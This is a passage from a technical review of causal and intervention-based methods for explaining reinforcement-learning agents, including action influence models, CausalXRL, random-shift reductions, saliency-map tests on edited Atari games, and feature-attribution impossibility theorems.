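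The method answers "Why did you build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports only the first variable on the path, the last variable before the reward, and the reward itself. It answers "Why not build a barracks?" by using the equations to work out the conditions under which a barracks would have been the better choice, then reporting how they differ from the actual conditions. In the published example, the agent had one depot, and the best number according to the model was three. The answer was that building a depot was more desirable because it gave the agent more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

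"More desirable" here means more desirable according to the fitted equations. The method never runs the policy. Suppose a faulty agent builds a depot whenever the game clock shows three minutes, whatever else is happening. If someone asks why it built the depot, the method will give much the same answer as before, because the depot still has the same consequences.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, concedes that the equations model the environment rather than the policy, so they explain "why an action would be a good idea" and not why the agent chose it. To model the choice, the follow-up fits a small decision tree that predicts the action from the state. The table compares how often each approach predicted the agent's next action. Action influence models predict it by assuming that the agent will take the action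 whose equation implies the largest change, and the table gives their best result from three ways of fitting the equations.

| Task | Action influence model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree did better on all six tasks. The gap is small in StarCraft II, presumably because a competent player usually does what helps.

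However, a tree fitted to logs finds associations. If a lamp always matches a sensor, the tree may split on either of them. The follow-up also keeps only the tree's variables that lie on the path from the action to the reward, which can remove the variable that triggered the action. In one example, the tree predicted "build a depot" from the number of army units (4) and the number of barracks (1). The method dropped the number of barracks as causally irrelevant because building a depot doesn't affect it. But the policy may well have been responding to that number, since a variable can prompt an action without being changed by it.

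### What people learned from the explanations

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people recruited online, divided equally into four groups. The first group saw only recordings of the StarCraft II agent. The second also received explanations that named variables an action was likely to increase. The third received abstract causal explanations, and the fourth received more detailed ones. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

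The group given abstract causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, and the group given detailed ones averaged 10.20. The group told which variables an action would increase averaged 8.97, and the group given no explanations averaged 8.53, barely more than the 8 points for answering "I don't know" every time. Only the group given abstract causal explanations scored significantly higher than the two non-causal groups.

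Participants also rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficiently detailed than the explanations that named variables. However, they did not report understanding the agent significantly better, and their trust did not improve significantly on any of four measures. The researchers suggest that participants may need more interaction with the agent to develop trust, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

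Better predictions don't show that the explanations identified what drove the agent's choices. Someone who learns that marines require depots can predict what a sensible player will do next, and this agent mostly played sensibly. The same knowledge would mislead them about the agent that builds depots on a fixed schedule.

The follow-up's study, with 90 participants, fits this reading. Its explanations added the later action that the current one makes possible, such as the attack that training marines enables. Participants did better with these explanations than with none in all three test scenarios. They did significantly better than with ordinary causal explanations in only one, where they got 81% of answers right against 50%. In that scenario, participants worked alongside the agent and had to choose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's, and knowing what an action makes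 possible is especially useful for that choice.

### Learning the graph from experience

Someone who draws the causal graph by hand must already know how the environment works. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience instead. Their world model predicts each variable only from its direct causes.

The inputs are the state and action variables at one time step. The outputs are the state variables at the next step and outcomes such as a crash. The rule for drawing arrows is

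uᵢ → vⱼ exactly when uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent given all the other inputs

Yu and colleagues prove that this rule recovers the correct graph if the data are faithful to it and the outputs are independent of each other given the inputs. Holding all other inputs fixed is appropriate here because the rule is meant to find direct effects over a single step.

They also prove that the correct graph is the same whatever policy produced the data, as long as the data remain faithful. This is useful for modelling the environment, but it means that we can't infer from the graph which policy was used. In the model, the action is an input with no arrows leading into it.

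The method uses attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the action, to find which state variables matter under that action. It ignores arrows whose weights fall below a threshold. This gives each action its own graph, as in an action influence model, but the method also works for continuous actions such as setting a throttle.

The method explains an action by simulating the next few steps and keeping the paths that lead to reward. In a StarCraft II exercise that rewards training marines, one explanation was that the agent built supply depots because this would raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps. The policy affects the simulated consequences by choosing the later actions, but the simulation takes the first action, the one being explained, as given.

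In an environment designed to contain misleading correlations, the method correctly identified 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies, compared with 90.0% for attention without causal discovery. In the StarCraft II exercise, attention alone produced chains in which the number of depots grew simply because time passed.

The learned graph also depends on what the agent has tried. In the StarCraft II task, it lacked an arrow from the number of workers to income, although more workers do collect more minerals, because the agent had rarely tried building more of them. In a spacecraft-landing task, the method found no causes for the craft coming to rest, and Yu and colleagues concluded that resting wasn't an important consideration in the policy. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the data contained too little evidence about what makes the craft rest, and this lack of evidence doesn't show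 what the policy responds to.

Yu and colleagues also train agents inside the learned model and argue that this makes explanations from the model more faithful to the agent's intentions. The argument has some merit, because the model's predictions helped shape the policy. But that influence helps explain how training produced the policy, and the trained policy selects actions without the model.

Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*. They fit a causal model to a simulated mobile network and its rewards, and use it to explain why certain actions lead to higher reward.

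### CausalXRL

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) remove actions from the arrows of their causal graphs and connect broader features, such as how many units of each type the two sides have in a strategy game. They argue that an arrow labelled "attack" would add little to watching the game, because attacking units can do nothing except destroy the enemy's base.

The main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid. The agent plays blue against a red program that won a MicroRTS competition. Experts first choose the features.

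1. Replay many episodes and record the features each time one of them changes.
2. Pick one feature as the treatment and another as the outcome.
3. Predict the outcome's next change from the treatment and all the remaining features, using Bayesian additive regression trees. This technique adds up many small decision trees and also gives a range of uncertainty. The elapsed game time is a further input, so that the method doesn't mistake events from the same stage of the game for causes of each other.
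4. Compute f(1, x) − f(0, x), the predicted effect of raising the treatment from 0 to 1 while the remaining features keep their values x. For standardised counts, this means going from the average to one standard deviation above it.
5. Draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero.
6. Repeat for every treatment and outcome.

The result is a global graph of the recorded play. To make a local graph, the method runs a single game state through the same fitted trees and labels each arrow with the estimated effect in that state.

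In one local graph, blue barracks increased the number of blue Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and these reduced the number of red Heavy units, which are strong at close range. Blue's Ranged and Heavy units also had negative effects on each other, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in what the agent produces. In the steps that followed, a new blue Ranged unit destroyed a red Heavy, which is consistent with the graph but is only a single case.

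The choice of a 95% threshold affects which arrows appear. When the researchers raised the threshold for a global graph from 90% to 95%, the arrow from red barracks to red Heavy units disappeared, even though Heavies can only come from barracks. At 99%, the arrows in both directions between blue Ranged and blue Heavy units also disappeared. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect, and the production trade-off is one of the less certain findings.

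To test fidelity, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's actions to the graph and predicted each action from the features with arrows pointing to that action. They compared the results with a linear model and a decision tree that could use every state feature.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
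| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL was the most accurate on three of the four tasks. It built its graph for MicroRTS-Lite in half a second, compared with 20.9 seconds for the PC algorithm.

These accuracies are weaker evidence about causes than they appear. The test included only steps in which the action had at least one arrow into it. The prediction from each supposed cause also used features that the graph does not count as causes, so the accuracy doesn't show that the supposed causes were sufficient. A feature can also predict an action without causing it. The strategic graphs in the MicroRTS examples contain no actions, so this test doesn't directly assess them.

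The researchers then showed the graphs to eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. With local graphs, the participants answered all eight prediction questions correctly. Without graphs, they could look back at earlier states and see Shapley-based scores for each feature, and they answered four of the eight correctly. One of the published questions was which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavies. This is about the course of the game rather than the agent's choice, and participants who had a graph could look for the answer there.

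On average, participants rated the local graphs between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5 for explanation and trust. The global graph scored 3.75 for containing enough information, and one participant wanted it to show whether each effect was positive or negative. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

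### Adjusting for effects of the treatment

CausalXRL assumes that nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome once we hold the remaining features fixed. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that their features include all the relevant state variables. But including them all isn't enough, because the back-door criterion also forbids adjusting for effects of the treatment.

A closely related mistake in epidemiology is the "Table 2 fallacy", which means putting every coefficient from one regression in a single table and reading them all as the same kind of effect. Westreich and Greenland popularised the term in 2013, according to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* gives the example of regressing health on education, occupation and income, where education influences occupation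 and both influence income. If no other confounders exist, the coefficient for income can represent its total effect on health, but the coefficient for education leaves out any benefit that comes through a better job or higher pay. As *Not always towards the null* explains, adjusting for a variable on the path from cause to outcome closes that path, which biases the estimate of the total effect.

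Barracks raise the same problem, because they affect a battle through the units they produce. Suppose each blue barracks adds one Ranged unit per step, and each Ranged unit removes half a red Heavy per step. If we know the current number of Ranged units, also knowing the number of barracks doesn't help us predict how many Heavies red will lose in the next step. The estimated effect of barracks on Heavies should therefore be zero, even though one extra barracks would leave red with 0.5 fewer Heavies after two steps and 1.5 fewer after three.

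Both results are correct, because zero is the direct effect over one step and the other figures are total effects over longer periods. Adjusting for everything is defensible if we read each arrow as a direct effect over one step, as Yu and colleagues do. To learn what would happen if the agent built another barracks, we would have to simulate all the variables forward together. Following the arrows by eye may give the direction of the effect, but not its size.

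Even the one-step reading is problematic in CausalXRL because its regressions, as published, omit the outcome's current value, which Yu and colleagues include. For example, red can lose more Heavies when it has more. If blue also tends to build Ranged units when it faces many Heavies, the number of Ranged units will predict Heavy losses even if the Ranged units never fire.

Adjusting for a variable can also create associations where no effect exists. Suppose blue has fewer workers when it spends its resources on barracks, and also when red attacks. Among states with the same number of workers, red will tend to have attacked less in those where blue has more barracks. Red's plan of attack is not a recorded feature, but it probably influences what red builds next. Holding the number of workers fixed would then make blue's barracks appear to affect red's production.

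When the features include the action, adjusting for it removes the agent's response from the estimated effect. For example, if a spacecraft tilts, the agent fires an engine to correct it. With the action held fixed, the estimated effect of tilt on later tilt describes how the craft moves when the agent doesn't respond to the tilt.

The strategic graphs for MicroRTS leave out actions, so the estimated effects include the agent's responses. For example, the effect represented by an arrow from red Heavies to blue Ranged units would include the agent's decisions to build Ranged units in reply. Such arrows are the closest these graphs come to explaining the agent's choices, but they also reflect how many resources blue had and how many units it lost in battle.

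### Random shifts and a single cause of the return

Randomising the actions avoids the need to choose what to adjust for. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues add a small random shift to each action before the agent carries it out:

executed action = Aₜ + δAₜ, where δAₜ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero

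The policy receives the resulting state and selects actions as usual. Because the shifts are random, they cause any systematic difference in return between episodes with different shifts.

An episode contains hundreds of states and actions, so the method condenses them into a single number Z, which serves as the only cause of the return Y:

Z = τ(states, actions)

Y = αZ + noise

A second function, ω, converts a set of shifts into one shift of Z. The method learns τ, ω and α together.

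There are two ways to work out what a set of shifts does. We can run the shifted episodes and summarise them using τ, or we can take the two-variable model and shift Z by the amount that ω gives. If the summary is good, both routes lead to the same distribution of Z and Y. The consistency loss measures the average mismatch:

L = E_i [ D( P_episodes(Y, Z | shifts i) ‖ P_model(Y, Z | Z shifted by ω(i)) ) ]

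Here E_i is an average over sets of shifts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The method treats the first distribution as Gaussian to make D easy to calculate. In the two-variable model, the shifts can't act on Y directly, so they can affect the return only through Z.

A second penalty keeps the distribution of Z close to a bell curve. In simulations where the shifts were weak compared with the noise, removing this penalty gave Z a distribution with several peaks, and Z matched the known answer less closely.

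For readability, τ is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable at each time step. Heat maps of these curves show, for example, which joint angles raise Z at the moment a ball arrives. But this sum can't represent a pure interaction, such as an exclusive-or rule.

### When is the learned cause unique?

If many different summaries fitted equally well, the one that the method happened to find would explain little. Kekić and colleagues prove that if a summary with exact consistency exists, it is the only one, apart from rescaling Z or adding a constant. The theorem assumes that:

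- each state and action equals a function of its causes plus noise
- this noise is independent of the noise in the rewards, and its distribution has a Fourier transform that is never zero, as is true of a Gaussian
- Z has some effect on Y
- consistency holds for every possible set of shifts, including shifts to the states.

The proof starts with two exact summaries. Both must give the same expected value of Z under every set of shifts, so the difference between them averages to zero whatever the shift. For each shift, this average weights the difference by the shifted noise distribution, which makes it a convolution of the two. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into the product of a noise factor and a difference factor. The noise factor is never zero, so the difference factor must be zero everywhere, and the two summaries are identical.

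The theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact summary exists. Kekić and colleagues construct a family of models that have one, and their method found the known solution on ten random members of this family. But their experiments with agents don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the experiments shift the actions but not the states. The researchers also conjecture that if the shifts leave gaps in the range of possible values, infinitely many summaries can reduce the consistency loss to zero. The heat maps for real agents therefore need independent checks.

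### A pendulum and a table-tennis robot

The first task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there by applying a limited torque. The researchers drew 100,000 sets of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each. They shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and counted the reward from the remaining steps.

For one policy, the heat maps linked high returns to pendulums that started at the bottom right and swung clockwise, and low returns to those that started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The physics of the task is the same in both directions, so the difference had to come from the policy. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the average rewards for the two starting positions. Since each episode starts at a random position, this comparison is a randomised experiment. An earlier version of the method, in which τ and ω had to be linear, did not detect this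 bias.

For another policy, ω indicated that more negative torque would raise the return. Recordings of the episodes showed that this was because the policy sometimes let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then pushed it through a full circle to get it upright again.

In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to hit table-tennis balls back to a target. Its return was high when the arm swung back first and came forward as the ball arrived, and low when it came forward too early. Returns were also lower for balls that flew towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. Of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side than the inner, which fitted this pattern.

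These findings are about the return, so they show which situations the robot handles badly but not which inputs cause it to move as it does. The ball's path before contact doesn't depend on the robot, so it can affect the return only through how well the robot deals with it. A variable can therefore affect the return because the policy fails to respond to it. If the policy ignored the ball's height, for example, height would have no direct effect on the action but could have a large effect on the return, because the arm would keep missing high balls.

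### Finding the trigger

The table sets out what each method explains and how the policy enters into the explanation.

| Method | What it explains | Role of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues, action influence model | the action's consequences | supplies the training data |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, decision tree | the action, by association | the tree imitates it |
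| Yu and colleagues, causal world model | the action's consequences over several steps | chooses the later actions |
| Zhang and colleagues, strategic graph | how features change during play | mixed with the game's rules and the opponent |
| Kekić and colleagues, random shifts | the return | chooses the actions before each shift |

Suppose we applied these methods to the agent that builds a depot at three minutes. The action influence model and the causal world model would correctly show that the depot allowed more marines. Random shifts to the agent's actions, adapted to a game with discrete choices, might correctly show that building earlier would raise the return. A decision tree might split on the clock, but it might equally well split on the number of depots if the agent usually had one depot at three minutes. To find the trigger, we could take a recorded state from just before three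 minutes, change only the clock and run the policy again.

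## Do the explanations hold when the environment is changed?

Researchers seldom test published explanations of agents by experiment. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright areas of the map as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed a reason for its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence.

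One of the three concerned Seaquest, a submarine game. The researchers suspected that their agent hadn't learned to surface for air, so they watched more games and saw that it died mainly of suffocation. In the other two, researchers edited the screen. They put an extra pellet beside a route that a Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent passed the pellet and kept to its old route. They turned a triangle of attackers in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Both results fit the claim that the agents had memorised what to do.

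Some of the other claims were too vague to test. One was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove it. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing down in advance which concept the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow.

### Editing the game instead of the picture

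An Atari game renders each screen from positions, scores and other values stored in its memory. Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept in question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | moving the player somewhere else |

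In a fat-hand intervention, the experimenter means to change one variable but also changes another that affects the result.

Most saliency maps are made by distorting the agent's input, for example by blurring a patch of the screen. Editing the game state is usually a better test of an explanation. The game draws the resulting screen, so it is less likely to be unlike those the agent saw in training. Editing also lets researchers change the things that people's explanations mention. To test the claim that an agent aims at a gap in a wall, a researcher can move the gap, whereas blurring leaves it in place. The game can then continue from the edited state, so the researcher can record hundreds of steps of behaviour instead of a single output.

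State edits can still produce situations that never occur in play. For example, a researcher can set the displayed score to 3,000 at the start of a game, although every ordinary game starts at zero.

### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

Atrey and colleagues ran three experiments on agents without memory using ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which a researcher can set the state directly.

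In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows, and people often cite tunnels as evidence that agents plan. In one frame, the saliency map was bright over the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers slid the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became fainter on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original pattern didn't return. The brightness therefore depended heavily on location.

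In Amidar, the player has to walk along every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have memorised a route and used the score to keep its place. The researchers tested this with four edits to the displayed score:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
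- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it at every step.

All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, typically because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score on the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27 on maps made by masking whole objects, and between −0.10 and −0.02 on maps made by blurring.

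Changing the score changed the agent's results, so the map correctly highlighted the score as relevant. But its brightness did not indicate how much a given change would affect those results. The experiment also does not establish that the agent used the score to track where it was in the game, because an unfamiliar score might have disrupted the network for other reasons.

The third experiment tested whether enemies become brighter on the maps as they approach the player, as they seemed to when the researchers watched the game. The comparison is clearest in the blur-based maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, distance and brightness had a weak negative correlation for all five enemies, from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Most of the association in the recorded frames was therefore not an effect of distance on brightness.

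The Breakout and enemy experiments changed the game and measured how the saliency map responded. They show that brightness on the map doesn't reliably track tunnels or nearby enemies. To test whether the agent ignores tunnels or fails to avoid enemies, they would have had to record where it sends the ball or how it moves. Atrey and colleagues say that their choice of agent was arbitrary and that their subject is the method of explanation. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but can't establish an explanation without other evidence.

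They also warn that repeated interventions may work badly on agents with memory, which could remember the earlier ones. Huber and colleagues add that the procedure is hard to apply to thousands of states because people must inspect the maps, both to form the hypotheses and to check them.

### Predicting which way an agent will go wrong

Déletang and colleagues measure behaviour directly. They first place a trained agent in test environments and intervene to find which questions are worth asking. They then write a causal model of a few variables, such as "cue", "position" and "final choice", and estimate its probabilities from simulated runs. They use the model to answer the questions and recommend checking the answers in the simulator.

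They estimate each probability by starting from a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, and updating it with the counts. For two outcomes, this is the same as adding one imaginary run with each outcome. If an agent succeeds in all 250 runs, its estimated probability of success is 251/252, or 0.996. If it fails in all of them, the estimate is 0.004. Both values recur throughout their results and probably represent success or failure in every run.

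In the T-shaped maze, the agent without memory appeared to be keeping to one wall as a reminder of the cue. If so, pushing it to the opposite wall should send it to the wrong arm. The push cut its probability of success to 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

Those figures mean that the agent chose the wrong arm almost every time, as the explanation had implied. If the push had merely confused the agent, it would probably have chosen correctly about half the time. The agent with memory stayed at 0.996 after the same push, so the push had not made the maze too hard.

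The pick-up experiment tested whether success in one set of situations carries over to others. An agent had to reach a reward in a square room. Agent A trained with rewards anywhere in the room, and agent B with rewards only in the southern quadrant. Before moving the reward, the researchers tested both agents with rewards only in the south, and the agents looked equally capable, with success probabilities of 0.988 and 0.965.

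| Reward placed in the | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| south | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| west | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| east | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| north | 0.985 | 0.230 |

Agent B did worst in the north, the quadrant furthest from the south, where it had trained. Déletang and colleagues take this as a sign of partial generalisation. However, the west and east are equally far from the south, and the difference between their results (0.711 and 0.507) remains unexplained.

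This experiment shows where agent B fails but not what it responds to. The agent may head south by habit and find other rewards by accident, or it may see the reward but have learned too little about moving north. To tell these apart, an analyst could remove the reward and see where the agent goes. As a further refinement, Déletang and colleagues suggest dividing the room into areas smaller than quadrants.

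### Pong agents that watch the wrong paddle

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay, so an agent can track the ball by watching either the ball or the paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the ball's height and the paddle's across 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame.

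The researchers noticed the problem while inspecting agents they had designed to be readable. These agents receive a list of objects, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree's choice depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. They suggest that the opponent's position was more reliable than the ball's because the ball flickers on screen.

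Ordinary image-based agents have no such tree. Their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were playing sensibly. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the scores of both the image-based and the readable agents fell to the level of random play.

The image-based agents might have failed against an invisible opponent simply because the screen looked strange. A second edit, "lazy enemy" Pong, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. Every object looks normal, and only the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle has changed.

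Delfosse and colleagues also trained readable agents without giving them the opponent's position. These agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 17.2 for readable agents that received the position. They also played well when the opponent was invisible, as they had to, because hiding it didn't change their inputs. The result still confirms that an agent can play the edited game well without seeing the opponent.

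*HackAtari* (2024) turned such edits into a collection of modified Atari games. It reports that agents could learn lazy-enemy Pong when they trained on it. The trouble arises when an agent has trained only on the original game.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games. The games' original code is proprietary, so they edit the values in a game's working memory while it runs. In lazy-enemy Pong, they hold the opponent still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent by overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

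The edits mostly make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent that fails at an easier game has probably been relying on something that the edit removed, whereas failure at a harder game may be due to the difficulty. The table shows typical scores for agents trained with three different algorithms, only on the original games.

| Game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 19 | 18 | 9 |
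| Pong, lazy enemy | −15 | −15 | 6 |
| Breakout, original | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Freeway, original | 27 | 31 | 33 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 0 | 8 | 35 |
| Kangaroo, original | 9,669 | 13,525 | 6,244 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 19 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, five of the six algorithms tested went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, so its agents probably relied much less on the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues suggest several reasons, including smoother updates during training, but haven't tested each one separately.

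In Breakout, recolouring the bricks changes a large part of the screen, but the DQN and PPO agents scored about the same as before. Their scores almost disappeared when the ball and paddle were recoloured, although this changes far fewer pixels. This suggests that their policies depended specifically on how the ball or paddle looked, and that the agents were not failing simply because the picture was unfamiliar.

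In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and stopping the cars should make this trivial. The agents that scored 0 with the cars stopped must have been relying on moving traffic in some way. The score doesn't show how, since an agent could be waiting for a gap that never comes or walking into a stationary car.

Scores fall in Kangaroo for a different reason. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more reward than climbing, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys takes away the agents' main source of points, so their scores would collapse even if they understood the game perfectly and were pursuing the reward they were trained on. The low score results from a badly chosen reward and is not evidence that the agents relied on a misleading cue.

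To check that the edits made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the edited version for another 15. The human players' scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. Even the IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games. Readable agents with decision trees did better, losing less than 30% in nine games, but most edits to the gameplay still caused large drops.

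The comparison with people is imperfect because everyone played the edited version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' policies were fixed. The human results are good evidence that the edited games are playable and mostly easier, but weaker evidence that people had relied on the right features from the start.

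*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found the same kind of shortcut in language-model agents that learn through reinforcement learning when to call a tool. The agents learned to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt instead of what the task required. The shortcut grew stronger as the cue matched the task more often, and it largely disappeared when the match fell below about 80%. An extra reward for calling a tool only when the task needed it removed the shortcut without lowering performance. If Pong agents behave similarly, training them against an opponent that follows the ball less closely might stop them from relying on the opponent.

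Researchers can change only so much of an old game by editing its memory. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules, the objects and how the game draws them. Its stated purposes include testing agents in counterfactual situations to see whether they have learned the wrong goal.

### What saliency benchmarks measure

The Pong maps would be less worrying if a benchmark could identify the misleading ones in advance. Huber and colleagues ran two checks on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. In one, they randomised the network's layers. In the other, they hid the screen and uncovered it bit by bit, in the order of importance given by the map.

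Randomising a network's layers can show that an explanation method is bad but can't show that it is good, because a map that changes with the network may still be wrong. LIME divides the picture into segments and scores each one. On one of three similarity measures, its maps remained very similar after randomisation, possibly because LIME outlines the same segments whatever the network has learned.

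Uncovering pixels gives a more informative ranking, but it favours methods whose settings suit the test. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, from those that took no more than three seconds per map, selected the ones that did well on this measure in ten sample states. This is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but an analyst who uses other settings may get worse maps than those in the benchmark.

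Neither check would necessarily have caught the problem in Pong. Both test whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output, and the ball's pixels may do so. The mistake is to conclude from a highlighted ball that the agent uses the ball's position to place its paddle. Checking that conclusion requires moving the ball and the opponent separately.

### When a score can't show how the output will change

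Some explanations fail for a mathematical reason. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study scores that people use to predict what a model would do if one input changed slightly. Their theorems cover every scoring method that has two properties:

- **Completeness**: the scores add up to the difference between the present output and the average output over a set of baseline inputs, Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
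- **Linearity**: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Both properties hold for SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, and for integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a straight line from the baseline to the current input.

To see what goes wrong, suppose two irrigation agents decide how much to water from the temperature alone, and the baseline is 10 degrees. Agent A gives no water at 10 degrees and 0.05 litres more for each degree above that, so it gives 1 litre at 30 degrees. Agent B also gives none at 10 degrees. It adds 0.15 litres per degree up to 20 degrees, where it gives 1.5 litres, and then cuts back by 0.05 litres per degree, so it also gives 1 litre at 30 degrees.

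Completeness requires the temperature's score at 30 degrees to be 1 for both agents. But if the day gets one degree warmer, agent A gives more water and agent B gives less, so a positive score doesn't mean raising the input will raise the output. Nor does a score of zero mean the input has no effect. A third agent could give 1 litre at both 10 and 30 degrees, which makes the score zero, and still change its output sharply just above 30.

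Suppose someone must decide from the score alone whether the output is rising or falling. Agents A and B have the same score, so this person must answer "falling" with the same probability h for both. The answer is correct with probability 1 − h for agent A, whose output is rising, and h for agent B, whose output is falling. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who guessed without looking at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for every complete and linear method and every pair of behaviours someone might want to tell apart.

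The proof requires the input to vary continuously around its current value, although the researchers say similar results hold for discrete inputs with more than a few values. The baseline must include values outside the small range in question, and the possible models must be flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the current input, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

The theorems do not apply where these assumptions fail. Most scoring methods describe a linear model correctly because its output changes at a constant rate with each input. A signal that is only on or off has just one alternative value, so there is no behaviour at nearby values for the score to miss. The gradient, the slope of the output at the present input, correctly predicts the effect of a very small change because it ignores the distant baseline. Extra knowledge about what kind of model was likely to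 result could also help.

Conditional Shapley values, which treat one input as evidence about another, fall outside the theorem for a different reason. When inputs are correlated, they can credit an input that the model ignores, which violates linearity. They would still give the two irrigation agents the same score, because they are complete and that result depended only on completeness.

The theorems concern the worst case, and the networks people train may compute less irregular functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on randomly generated polynomials and on models trained on eight standard datasets, and found that they can fail there too. Those datasets involve classifying tabular data and images, so it is still unclear how often the problem affects trained agents.

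They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For example, we can enter 31 degrees to find out what agent B does on a warmer day. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) addresses a related problem. It proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can avoid this. However, a group score couldn't show whether a Pong agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle.

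### An explanation that matches the physics

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the December 2025 survey that computes importance from a model of the environment, does this with CartPole, a task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole's angle ranked first, with an importance of 1.00, and the survey counts this as a success because the angle is critical for balancing. But the angle can be critical to the physics of balancing without being the main driver of the agent's actions, so the ranking could still be wrong about the policy.

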